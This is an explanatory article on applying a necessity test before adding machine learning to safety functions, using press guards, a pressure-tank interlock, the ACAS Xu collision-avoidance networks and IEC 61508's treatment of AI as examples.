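# Necessity tests for adding machine learning to safety-critical functions

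## What a necessity test asks and the safety terms it uses

A necessity test requires someone to show that no adequate alternative with less risk or uncertainty would achieve a given purpose. Courts apply such tests to laws that restrict rights. Engineers and regulators can apply them to safety equipment, where manufacturers have begun to offer machine learning (ML) for jobs that simpler devices have done for decades. An ML component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A conventional alternative is a design without ML that could do the same job, such as a mechanical guard, a fixed-rule controller, a lookup table or a procedure that people follow. Under a necessity test, anyone who wants to use an ML component in a function that protects people must show that no conventional alternative would do.

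### A press, a light curtain and a camera

On some factory presses that bend or stamp metal, a worker puts the metal in by hand before the ram comes down. One way to protect the worker's hands is a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening. *Presence Sensing Devices*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, requires the ram to stop if any part of the worker's body is in the beams on the downstroke. If the device develops a fault, the stopping action must still work, and the press must not begin another stroke until someone has corrected the fault.

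ISSA's *Light curtains / light grids* (2020), a leaflet from an international body for machine safety, gives a simple formula for the curtain's minimum distance from the danger zone, S = (K × T) + C, where K is the speed of the approaching hand, T is the total time the press needs to react and stop, and C is an added margin. For a hand moving at 2,000 millimetres a second and a press that reacts and stops in 0.2 seconds, the curtain must be at least 400 millimetres away, plus the margin.

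The other option is a camera with a trained person detector. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS have built one for a robot arm, which raises the same issues as a press. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) describe a hall that the arm shares with workers and driverless transport vehicles. The arm must stop for a person but carry on when a vehicle passes, and a light barrier can't tell the two apart. Fraunhofer IKS says on its *PROTECT* project page that the camera surpasses light barriers and makes the whole system more efficient. On a press, a similar camera might stop the ram for a hand and ignore a sheet of metal. The light curtain is then the comparator, meaning the design that the ML design is judged against.

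### How reliable the function has to be

A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the press's closing ram. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Both definitions appear in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). A safety function puts or keeps equipment in a safe state when a particular hazard arises. For the press, the function is to stop the ram when a hand is in the way. It covers the whole chain from sensor to brake, so a worn brake makes it a poor safety function even if the detector is excellent.

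IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 up to SIL 4, the strictest. For a function that faces no more than one demand a year, the grade depends on the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when something calls on it. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces the bands:

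| SIL | Average PFD (low demand) | Failures when called on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

A household smoke alarm is a low-demand function, but the light-beam guard on a busy press is not, because hands may break the beams several times a shift. Some machinery standards rule out the low-demand rating altogether. For functions that are not low-demand, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The band is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1 and falls to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4.

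The risk that remains at a given PFD depends on how often the function is needed. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) give the rate of hazardous events as the demand rate times the PFD when the function has no other protection behind it. With a PFD of 0.005 and one demand every ten years, a hazardous event occurs about once in 2,000 years. In their example of a gas flare system, which has a second layer of protection, an increase from 2 to 20 demands a year lowers the permitted PFD from 0.005 to 0.0005 and raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

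### The safety case and the people around it

Someone then has to argue in writing that the function is good enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) quotes a defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The application matters because a light curtain that protects hands on one press may fail to protect them on another that takes longer to stop.

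The manufacturer makes the curtain or the camera. An integrator fits it to the press, works out the distance and connects it to the controls. The operator is the company that runs the press and maintains the device, though OSHA uses "operator" for the worker at the machine. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the European standard for equipment that detects people near machines, names designers, integrators and maintenance teams among its users. An assessor who is independent of all these parties judges the showing. In EU product law, the assessor is often a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated for the task. The regulator enforces the rules.

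The Ministry of Defence has one practice that comes close to a necessity test. When a project is weighing several options, it starts a generic safety case, develops it for each option, and closes the case for any option that is dropped. This keeps a record of the alternatives, but that is much less demanding than having to justify passing over the simplest one. The ministry's safety cases must also show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a British rule that introduces a comparison in a different way.

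### Why a trained detector costs more to justify

A light curtain's specification fits in one sentence: if something breaks a beam on the downstroke, the press must stop. The device can also be judged against an existing standard. *Two-Hand Control at Hydraulic Presses*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), recommends light-beam devices that conform to type 4 of EN 61496 for protecting people near a hydraulic press. A manufacturer who shows conformity has done much of what is needed to show that the device is safe.

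Nobody can write the equivalent sentence for "person". Kurzidem and colleagues call this a paradox of ML, because ML is most useful where no exact specification is possible, which leaves engineers with nothing exact to check it against. The training data stand in for the specification. The IET guide says that if engineers could define the right behaviour for every situation, they should arguably write the software by conventional methods. The best evidence that a job needs ML is that its rules are hard to write down, which also makes the safety argument difficult.

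Machine learning also reduces traceability. In conventional safety software, engineers derive a requirement from the hazard, break it into smaller requirements and then into code, and check each stage against the one before. An assessor can then trace a line of code back to the hazard it controls. A trained network has no such lines, only numerical parameters that a learning procedure has adjusted. The network also cannot learn the dangerous state from normal use, because nobody allows that state to occur. Engineers have to impose safety indirectly, as limits that the system may not cross.

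Written rules have gaps too. The IET gives the example of the rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red light, which doesn't cover broken signals or police officers who wave traffic through. When a written rule causes bad behaviour, an engineer can trace the behaviour back to that rule, but with a trained network it may be hard even to identify the missing case.

The evidence must therefore come mostly from testing on samples. Kurzidem and colleagues ran their detector on 2,520 images containing 7,532 marked people, and it missed 1,897 of them, about a quarter. They had deliberately picked hard images, with people behind boxes or under full covering, so this figure does not show how often the detector would miss people on an ordinary shift. Their target was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the highest rate SIL 1 allows. To reach it, they proposed pooling nine consecutive images,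 since the chance of missing someone in all nine is 0.2518⁹, or about four in a million.

The paper acknowledges that this works only if the misses are independent, but its examples suggest that they aren't. A worker who bends down to tie a shoe is about as hard to recognise in the ninth image as in the first. The calculation also compares a probability per run of images with a rate per hour, which is a different quantity.

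The IET thinks testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate the integrity that the SIL bands require, and stricter targets require more tests. Testing alone is not enough for conventional software either, but engineers have agreed methods for analysing its design. In 2024 the IET found no such agreement for AI. Retraining adds more work, since any change to the model requires new verification before the system returns to service.

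Engineers can limit the harm from ML errors by adding conventional protection. Kurzidem and colleagues pair their detector with an ordinary motion-detection algorithm, which can pick up moving people the detector misses. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* presents the camera approach as an assistance system in addition to light barriers. These designs are sensible, but they raise the question of what the ML adds to safety if the conventional part would have stopped the machine anyway.

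### Necessity, net benefit and acceptability

A necessity test, which determines whether the machine needs the ML, is separate from net-benefit and acceptability tests. A net-benefit test requires showing that a design's benefits outweigh the risks it adds, whether or not a better alternative exists. An acceptability test requires showing that the remaining risk is below a set level, whatever the benefits or alternatives. A SIL target belongs to the acceptability test. The press example shows how the three tests can give different results (the figures in the cases below are invented).

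Suppose the press stamps small parts and a light curtain would protect the worker well. The factory prefers a camera because it would cut needless stops and raise output by 5%, and the manufacturer can show that the camera meets the required failure rate. The camera therefore passes the acceptability test. It may also pass the net-benefit test, if the extra output is worth a slightly higher risk to the worker's fingers. But it fails the necessity test, because the light curtain protects the worker with less uncertainty.

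Now suppose the press bends large sheets that the worker has to hold, so the metal sits in the beams. No guard fits, the only protection is a rule to keep clear, and two workers are injured each year. A camera would reduce that to one injury every two years. It passes the necessity test if nothing simpler would work, and it passes the net-benefit test compared with the rule alone. If the regulator tolerates only one injury every hundred years, the camera still fails the acceptability test, and perhaps the factory should stop bending those sheets by hand.

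The claim that nothing simpler would work needs checking. OSHA describes this same situation and a conventional solution, in which the controls mute the curtain (switch it off) once the die is within a quarter of an inch of the workpiece, where there is hardly room for a finger. A factory would therefore not show necessity just by saying that the sheet would trip the curtain.

A camera can also pass the tests of necessity and acceptability but fail on net benefit. This could happen if it meets the failure target and is the only way to achieve its stated purpose, but that purpose is to save just four seconds a day.

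The result of the test therefore depends heavily on how the factory words the purpose, and whoever words it can determine the result. A light curtain is enough if the purpose is to stop the ram when a hand is in the way. If the ram must also never stop for metal, a trained detector may be the only option.

### The necessity step in law

Judges have long dealt with this difficulty through the legal test of proportionality. *Principle of Proportionality*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, takes the classic statement of the test from *Schräder*, a 1989 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about charges on businesses. The measure must be appropriate to a legitimate objective (suitability). If several appropriate measures exist, the authority must use the least onerous one (necessity). The charges must also not be out of proportion to the aim (proportionality in the strict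 sense). For the press, suitability means that the camera stops the ram when hands are in the way. The third step is close to a net-benefit test. None of the steps corresponds to an acceptability test, because proportionality sets no fixed limit on harm.

Canadian courts use the same steps in the *Oakes* test, named after a 1986 case. They first check that the objective is important enough, then assess rational connection, minimal impairment (the necessity step) and final balancing. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, the government must define its objective precisely before anyone can apply the minimal impairment step, and may not simply describe the means it has chosen. By that standard, "detect hands with a camera" would not count as an objective, because it describes a means.

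The courts have also had to decide what counts as an alternative. A government need not accept a less effective measure, but it can't dismiss one merely because it is slightly less effective. It has to show that no measure less harmful to the right would achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". Under the same rule, a factory would struggle to justify rejecting the curtain because of a few extra stops per shift. The courts do accept a measure that falls within a range of reasonable options.

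Final balancing rarely decides a Canadian case by itself. The department knows of one case where it did, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which the Supreme Court found a measure minimally impairing but rejected it at the balancing stage. The camera that saves four seconds a day is a similar example.

### Who loses when the evidence is missing

Whoever carries the burden of proof must supply the proof, and loses the decision if they don't. Under the *Oakes* test, the burden falls on whoever defends the limit on a right, usually the government, once a court has found that the limit exists. They must justify the limit on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Courts generally expect solid evidence, but accept reason and logic where the science is inconclusive or nobody could produce evidence. A government that fails any step of the test has not justified the measure, as the Centre for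 Constitutional Studies' *Oakes test* (2019) explains.

If nobody has compared the camera with a curtain for the press that stamps small parts, whether the camera can be used depends on who has the burden of proof. It can't be used if the manufacturer must prove that it is necessary, but on the same evidence it can be used if the regulator must prove that a curtain would be enough. If no rule assigns the burden, the question may never come up, because the factory chooses the camera for its own reasons and the assessor checks only what the rules require, perhaps a failure rate.

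British practice places a burden of proof on those who introduce new safety equipment. According to the IET, the enforcing authorities require, as necessary, a demonstration that a system is safe, and the guide recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty exists. But this duty to show that the camera is safe does not extend to showing that the press needs it. Who carries the burden also matters more for a trained detector than for a light curtain, because evidence from samples will often leave the question open, and an open question is decided against whoever carries the burden.

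## Comparing a machine-learning design with a simpler one

A necessity test rests on a five-step comparison. The assessor first states the function without naming a technology, then lists the options, starting with the simplest. The third step is to estimate the risk of each option, including any new hazards and false alarms, and the fourth is to discount each estimate according to the evidence behind it. The assessor then chooses an option. The arithmetic is easy, but modest changes in its inputs can reverse the result.

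### From the function to a list of options

A heated tank could burst if its pressure rose too far. A supplier might describe the safety function as "predict dangerous pressure from patterns in the sensor data", which almost nothing except an ML product can do. The description should instead state what the people near the tank need, which is "keep the pressure below 10 bar". It should also include other real requirements, such as how many needless shutdowns a year are acceptable. Somebody should write these down before anyone looks at products, because a requirement that appears only after a simple option has won is suspect.

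The list starts with removing the hazard, perhaps with a tank strong enough for the highest pressure the heater can produce. Fixed rules come next, such as a switch that cuts the heating at 10 bar. Interpretable ML is third. This is a trained model whose workings a person can follow, such as a short decision tree with readable thresholds. Opaque ML, such as a neural network with thousands of parameters, comes last. The designs are ordered by how hard it is to predict what they will do, not by safety, because a switch can stick and a network might do better.

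False alarms belong in the risk estimate as well as the budget, because an operator who has seen many of them may ignore a real one. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that needless alerts may distract pilots and lead them to distrust the system's advice.

### An interlock, a monitor and a backup

Suppose the tank already has an interlock, which cuts the heating when the pressure gets too high. Its PFD is 0.01, and the pressure climbs to a dangerous level once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year (all figures here are invented). That gives 0.001 dangerous events a year, or one every thousand years.

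The company wants to lower that figure and has two proposals. One is an ML monitor that watches the sensors and turns the heating down before the interlock has to act. It prevents 90% of demands on the interlock, which leaves 0.01 a year. But it sometimes misreads the sensors and turns the heating up when it should turn it down, which creates 0.05 new demands a year. The total is then 0.06 demands a year, so dangerous events fall to 0.0006 a year.

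The other proposal is a backup interlock of the same type. If the two devices failed independently, both would fail together once in 10,000 demands. In practice they share some causes of failure, such as a technician who calibrates both of them wrongly. If 10% of failures hit both devices at once, the PFD of the pair is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

and dangerous events fall to about 0.00011 a year.

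| Design | Demands a year | PFD | Dangerous events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock alone | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Interlock and ML monitor | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Interlock and backup | 0.1 | 0.00108 | 0.00011 |
| Interlock, backup and ML monitor | 0.06 | 0.00108 | 0.000065 |

The monitor cuts dangerous events by 40%, so it passes the net-benefit test, at least on safety. But it fails the necessity test because the backup cuts them by 89% and engineers already understand how interlocks fail.

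The net-benefit result holds as long as the monitor prevents more demands than it creates. It now prevents 0.09 a year and creates 0.05. The tank would be safer without the monitor if it created more than 0.09 a year or prevented fewer than half of the original demands.

The necessity result is harder to overturn. Even a monitor that created no new demands would reduce dangerous events only to 0.0001 a year, barely better than the backup. To match the backup, it could create no more than one new demand in about 1,200 years. The backup loses its advantage if the two interlocks share about 60% of their failures, which could happen if both relied on the same pressure sensor. It is also ruled out if there is nowhere to fit it. The monitor does better if the original demands rise above about six a year while the new ones stay at 0.05, but the tank would then no longer be a low-demand case, and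 the company would have to redo the calculation with hourly failure rates.

The result also depends on what counts as adequate. If the regulator allows 0.0002 dangerous events a year, the backup is enough. If the limit is 0.0001, the backup alone slightly exceeds it and the monitor alone far exceeds it, but the two together meet it. The supplier could then say that the plant needs the ML, but that claim depends on which alternatives were considered. An engineer might propose a backup of a different design that shares only 5% of its failures with the original, which gives 0.00006 a year without ML.

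### How much testing a claim needs

The example has so far taken every number at face value. The fourth step of the comparison is to check how far the evidence supports each number. For a trained component, that evidence is mostly a record of trials.

Suppose a device fails with probability p each time something calls on it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

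(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation 3/p works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The tester needs 299 trials without a failure to support a PFD of 0.01, and 2,995 to support 0.001. One failure raises the requirement from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

The trials must also resemble real use. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, consider hours of operation as evidence and note that if many copies of a system supply the hours, they must be alike and work in similar surroundings. They require 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The 3/p rule gives the SIL 4 figure for 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, the upper edge of the SIL 4 band. The SIL 1 figure is stricter because it matches the lower edge of its band, whereas the upper edge would need only 300,000 hours.

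One device would take about 34,000 years to run for 300 million hours, and a thousand devices together would take about 34 years. Retraining arguably produces a new device, so the count restarts at zero. Braband and Schäbe conclude that these hours are too hard to collect, so assessors will have to analyse the model itself.

Good designs can fail these tests too. Suppose a trained detector has a true PFD of 0.001, which nobody knows, and a conventional interlock has a well-established PFD of 0.01. Although the detector is ten times better, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, and the test then wouldn't show that it even matches the interlock. It has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995 trials needed to support its true figure. To have a 90% chance of passing that longer test, a detector would need a true PFD of about 0.000035. Real demands on the tank are also too rare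 to provide the trials. At 0.1 demands a year, 299 would take about 3,000 years. The tester has to use simulations or a test rig instead, and argue that they are realistic.

A necessity test that puts the burden of proof on the supplier will therefore reject some designs that really are better, and someone whom the better detector would have saved will be harmed. The defence of the test is that the assessor sees only the test record, and cannot tell from a short, clean record whether a detector is excellent or is mediocre and got lucky.

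Suppose the supplier in the tank example has run the monitor for 20 machine-years and it has never created a new demand. By the same reasoning, this record supports, at 95% confidence, an upper limit of 3/20, or 0.15 new demands a year, well above the 0.05 that the supplier claims. At that rate, the interlock would face 0.16 demands a year and dangerous events would rise to 0.0016 a year, which is worse than having no monitor. The supplier would need about 33 machine-years without a new demand to show any net benefit at this level of confidence, and 60 to support the original claim.

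The same discount should apply to the backup, since the 10% share of common failures is also an estimate. If the true share is 20%, there would be about 0.0002 dangerous events a year, still a third of the monitor's undiscounted figure. A regulator could reasonably choose a milder discount than 95% confidence, as long as it applies the same one to every option.

### ACAS Xu: replacing a table with a network

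In aviation, engineers have compared ML with simpler designs and published the numbers. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. Katz and colleagues describe it as a collection of if-then rules. As air traffic has grown, TCAS has produced many nuisance alerts. Engineers have found this hard to fix because changing any rule can alter the collision risk in ways that are difficult to predict.

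Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a lookup table. Before any flight, a computer uses a probabilistic model of encounters between aircraft to score every possible manoeuvre in every situation. In the air, the system looks up the scores and picks the best manoeuvre. The scores are calculated from an explicit model rather than learned through training, so the table is a sophisticated but conventional alternative to machine learning.

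ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, uses a table of scores that is too big for the computers on board. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started with a table of hundreds of gigabytes in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Cutting the number of entries by a factor of 180 reduced it to just over 2 GB, and they judged that a version below 120 MB would fit on older certified hardware. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, and it took up 2.4 MB.

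Of the simpler options considered, existing compression methods, which exploit repetition and symmetry in the table, didn't shrink it enough, and linear regression was far too crude. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different manoeuvre from the table in more than 6% of situations, compared with 2.02% for the network.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network led to fewer near-collisions than the table, 1.27 against 1.55 per 10,000. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoother behaviour between the table's grid points. But the network took 50 times as long to compute an answer, so they split it into 45 small networks, each covering part of the range. The first set of small networks was less safe than an updated version of the table, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. After two changes to the training, the networks' rate fell to 1.45.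 Over 10 million encounters, that is about 21 fewer near-collisions than the table's total of nearly 1,500, a difference that could easily be chance. The final networks also reversed their own advice slightly more often than the table, in 3.1% of encounters against 2.7%.

Later work found larger problems. In most situations the right advice is to do nothing, so a network can score well on average while doing badly when an aircraft has to turn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked five networks from a widely used public set against the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that did. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% agreement on turns for their single large network, so the weakness may be partly due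 to the networks' size and training. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined whole encounters, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next piece of advice, and concluded that the compressed system was unsafe.

One response was to keep part of the table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that uses formal verification to find the regions where the network might disagree with the table. The aircraft carries the table entries for those regions and uses the network everywhere else. For a restricted case with both aircraft at constant speed, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best versions take up roughly 122 to 218 MB, nearly all of it for the network.

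Christensen and colleagues built their own hybrids for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They compared the network with the table at every grid point and stored a correction wherever the two disagreed. The network matched the table at 99.65% of points for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones, and the stored corrections covered the rest. The hybrid is guaranteed to match the table only at the grid points, and the system rounds any real situation to the nearest one.

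This exhaustive check is possible because the table is an exact specification, which a person detector lacks. Engineers can test every case, so they don't need the 3/p rule. But the IET also treats an exact specification as a reason to use conventional software, and here the conventional version already exists and its only problem is its size.

### Was memory a good enough reason?

Julian and colleagues acknowledge that modern hardware can hold 2 GB, and that the 120 MB limit remained because of the time and expense of certifying a new aircraft computer. That is a legitimate reason to look for something smaller, but a weaker reason to choose a neural network, which would have needed its own certification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found that no method of certifying ML software yet existed.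 Choosing the network would therefore have meant replacing an expensive certification with one that nobody knew how to obtain.

The 2018 list also omitted binary decision diagrams, which represent a table as a chain of yes-or-no questions and store any repeated part only once. Boniol and colleagues used them to shrink each of the five ACAS Xu tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, about 12 MB in all. The diagrams give the same manoeuvre as the table in every situation on the grid. On small onboard computers, they took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to produce a result, while the networks took 70 to 500.

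The diagrams store the best manoeuvre but not the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to combine its advice when several aircraft are close at once. Boniol and colleagues say that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. The diagrams are therefore an adequate alternative for avoiding one intruder, and the networks fail the necessity test for that function. It is still unresolved whether avoiding several intruders requires a network that reproduces the scores. The hybrids that Christensen and colleagues built also omit the scores, so they have no advantage in this respect.

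An exact copy of the tables also reproduces their faults. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for safe behaviour, and four of the properties each failed in at least one table. Researchers had previously verified some of these four on a few of the networks. Agreement with the tables is therefore not quite the same as safety, but the standard requires it.

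Katz and colleagues write that regulators currently require airliners to carry TCAS, which uses if-then rules. None of the neural versions is required. A European Union regulation (2025) lets aeroplanes carry ACAS Xa, the table-based version for large aircraft, instead of the latest TCAS logic. It is less clear how many do. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* (2026), writes that commercial aircraft have used ACAS X for years and calls it AI-augmented. But Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation from the US aviation regulator, reported that nobody had applied for certification under the American equipment standard for ACAS Xa.

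The published design of ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft, uses optimised lookup tables, according to GlobalSpec's description of the standard. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes related equipment that was still in flight tests in 2026. Eight years after the network proposal, standards work has gone ahead with tables.

### Rudin's rule for opaque models

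Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has proposed something close to a necessity test for ML. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues against the common practice of deploying an opaque model and then using a separate method to explain its outputs. She would rather developers build models that people can understand from the start, and suggests criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision as fields where this could work.

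*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives her rule in its strict form. Nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision that deeply affects people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The paper predicts that opaque models would rarely, if ever, meet this condition. The rule is narrower than a full necessity test because it compares one kind of model with another, so a deployer could satisfy it without considering whether a pressure switch would be enough.

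The prediction could come true for two reasons. Interpretable models might nearly always match opaque ones, in which case the rule would rarely block a more accurate model. Or deployers might fail because nobody can prove that a matching interpretable model does not exist. They can only report that they looked for one and didn't find it. Read literally, the rule would then block opaque models even when they are much more accurate. A workable version would require a documented and competent search, much as Canadian courts accept a measure within a range of reasonable options.

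"Similar accuracy" also needs a definition. The ACAS Xu networks show that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to safety, so the comparison should concentrate on situations where a mistake would hurt someone. A model that is easy to read can still be hard to predict. TCAS rules are readable, but engineers still struggle to foresee the effects of changing one.

How often the two kinds of model perform equally well depends on the task and on what else the model has to do. In the ACAS Xu work, the network outperformed every decision tree that would fit in 100 MB. The largest trees made no more errors than the network, so their disadvantage was size rather than accuracy. But nobody could read through a tree of more than 100 MB, and it is doubtful whether such a tree is interpretable in any useful sense. One case can't show how often the two perform equally well in general, but it suggests that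 a deployer should report how accuracy changes as the simple model grows, not just the result for one convenient size.

### How a comparison goes wrong

A supplier can often make the ML design look better without falsifying any numbers, most easily by comparing it with a weak alternative. The tank monitor compares well with the lone interlock but poorly with the backup. A driverless car compares better with the average human driver than with a sober, attentive one, because the average includes drunk drivers.

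This can also happen without any intention to mislead. Christensen and colleagues report that their hybrids take up 4.76 MiB for horizontal manoeuvres and 222.83 MiB for vertical ones (a MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte), and they compare both with a 4,096 MiB table from a much larger system. Their simplified horizontal system has about 2.2 million grid points and the vertical one about 36 million. A plain list that stores the right manoeuvre for each point in one byte would take up about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the hybrids, and would need no network. The paper warns that its sizes are not estimates for a real ACAS X, and the result might differ at full scale.

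The wording of the purpose can also rule out simpler designs. "Fit in 120 MB" rules out the plain ACAS Xu table, and "keep every score" rules out the decision diagrams. Both may be real requirements. One test is whether the buyer would have insisted on them before anyone offered an ML product. If the tank's supplier adds that the system must warn operators ten minutes ahead, the plant should ask what its operators would do with that time.

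Leaving out new failure modes can be the most misleading omission. If the supplier counts the 90% of demands that the monitor prevents but leaves out the 0.05 demands a year that it creates, dangerous events appear to fall tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year, which is slightly better than with the backup. The design then appears to pass the necessity test, although it fails when the new demands are counted.

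People who dislike ML can bias the comparison too. They might take a conventional device's PFD from the sales brochure while discounting the ML figure to its 95% bound, or propose an alternative that nobody has built. They might also ignore the existing system's false alarms, which were a large part of the reason for replacing TCAS. An assessor can limit both kinds of bias by having the parties agree on the function, the options and the discount before anyone sees the results.

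## IEC 61508 and its companion reports on AI

IEC 61508 influences the choice of design mainly through tables that grade techniques at each SIL. Each table covers one stage of software development, such as architecture design or module testing. The grades are "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended", and a dash means no recommendation for or against.

A developer can skip a highly recommended technique, or use one marked "not recommended", but should record the rationale during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a help page from the industrial controls maker Omron, describes a similar duty to give a rationale under the hardware tables.

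The demands rise with the SIL. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry guide for assessors from The 61508 Association, includes an architecture checklist. The checklist adds semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams, at SIL 3 and formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and prove behaviour, at SIL 4. Developers may use other techniques that meet the spirit of the standard if the assessor finds them appropriate. The independence required of the assessor also increases, from a person who took no part in the work at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4, although a large company may be able to supply one from within.

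### What the entry on AI covers

The software architecture table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has one entry on artificial intelligence, which makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and marks AI "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, applies these grades to AI in general. The IET writes that in current practice AI components "may not be used to directly implement safety-related applications". That sounds like a ban, though "may not" could also mean "might not".

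The text of IEC 61508 does not support a ban on AI. A developer can use a technique marked "not recommended" by giving a rationale, and the entry's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The first edition (IEC, 2000) describes AI that forecasts faults from trends, corrects them, and helps with maintenance and supervision in diverse channels of a system. Its rules "might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". One of the entry's two references is a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs built from explicit rules. A neural network has no such rules, so the entry describes something close to the opposite of modern ML. Analog Devices quotes a line of this description from the 2010 edition, so that edition kept at least part of it.

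The poor grade may also have had more to do with correcting faulty data than with AI. The description refers readers to a warning, in the passage on error-correcting codes, that safety systems should normally discard faulty data rather than try to repair it.

The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, has a broader entry than IEC 61508, called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft amendment of April 2026 that would keep this entry and add guidance to clear up misunderstandings. The guidance would clarify, for example, that the table containing the entry covers software that runs in the railway system and does not directly cover support tools. The IEC 61508 entry does not mention ML. Read literally, it doesn't apply to a camera that looks for hands, because the camera isn't correcting faults. The 61508 Association's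 architecture checklist doesn't mention AI.

The rest of the tables are a bigger obstacle. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, reviews them row by row. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints the report in full. Many techniques carry over to AI, including simulation and black-box testing. But coding standards, which suit the software libraries underneath a network, are "very difficult" to apply to the trained model. Formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. Tracing a requirement such as "detect all pedestrians" down to the software means defining every kind of pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs. A developer who cannot apply a highly recommended technique must also give a rationale for leaving it out. IEC 61508 therefore doesn't ban ML, but it requires extensive justification for using a neural network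 at a high SIL.

A record of past use might replace some of this work. Under the first edition of IEC 61508, 300 failure-free runs count as evidence of a failure rate below 10⁻² per demand at 95% confidence, which agrees with the 3/p rule. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ at 99.9% confidence takes 690,000 runs. But the specification must have stayed the same throughout, and the 61508 Association expects a quantitative justification from anyone who counts several releases as one. A detector retrained every few months would be hard to qualify on this basis. Ladkin (2024) says in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that using statistical techniques to evaluate safety software is controversial.

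### Is the rationale a necessity test?

Like a necessity test, the duty to give a rationale places the burden on the developer. The rationale should refer to Annex C of the software part, which lists properties of good safety software, such as completeness, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The developer explains how the chosen technique delivers those properties, but does not have to compare it with a conventional alternative, as a necessity test would require.

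Annex C also grades the rigour of evidence, on a scale that the 61508 Association reproduces. R1 covers tests based on judgement, and field trials. R2 requires objective acceptance criteria, such as a measured level of test coverage. R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. Annex C informally recommends R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4. Testing a person detector against a pass mark on a well-designed set of images might reach R2.

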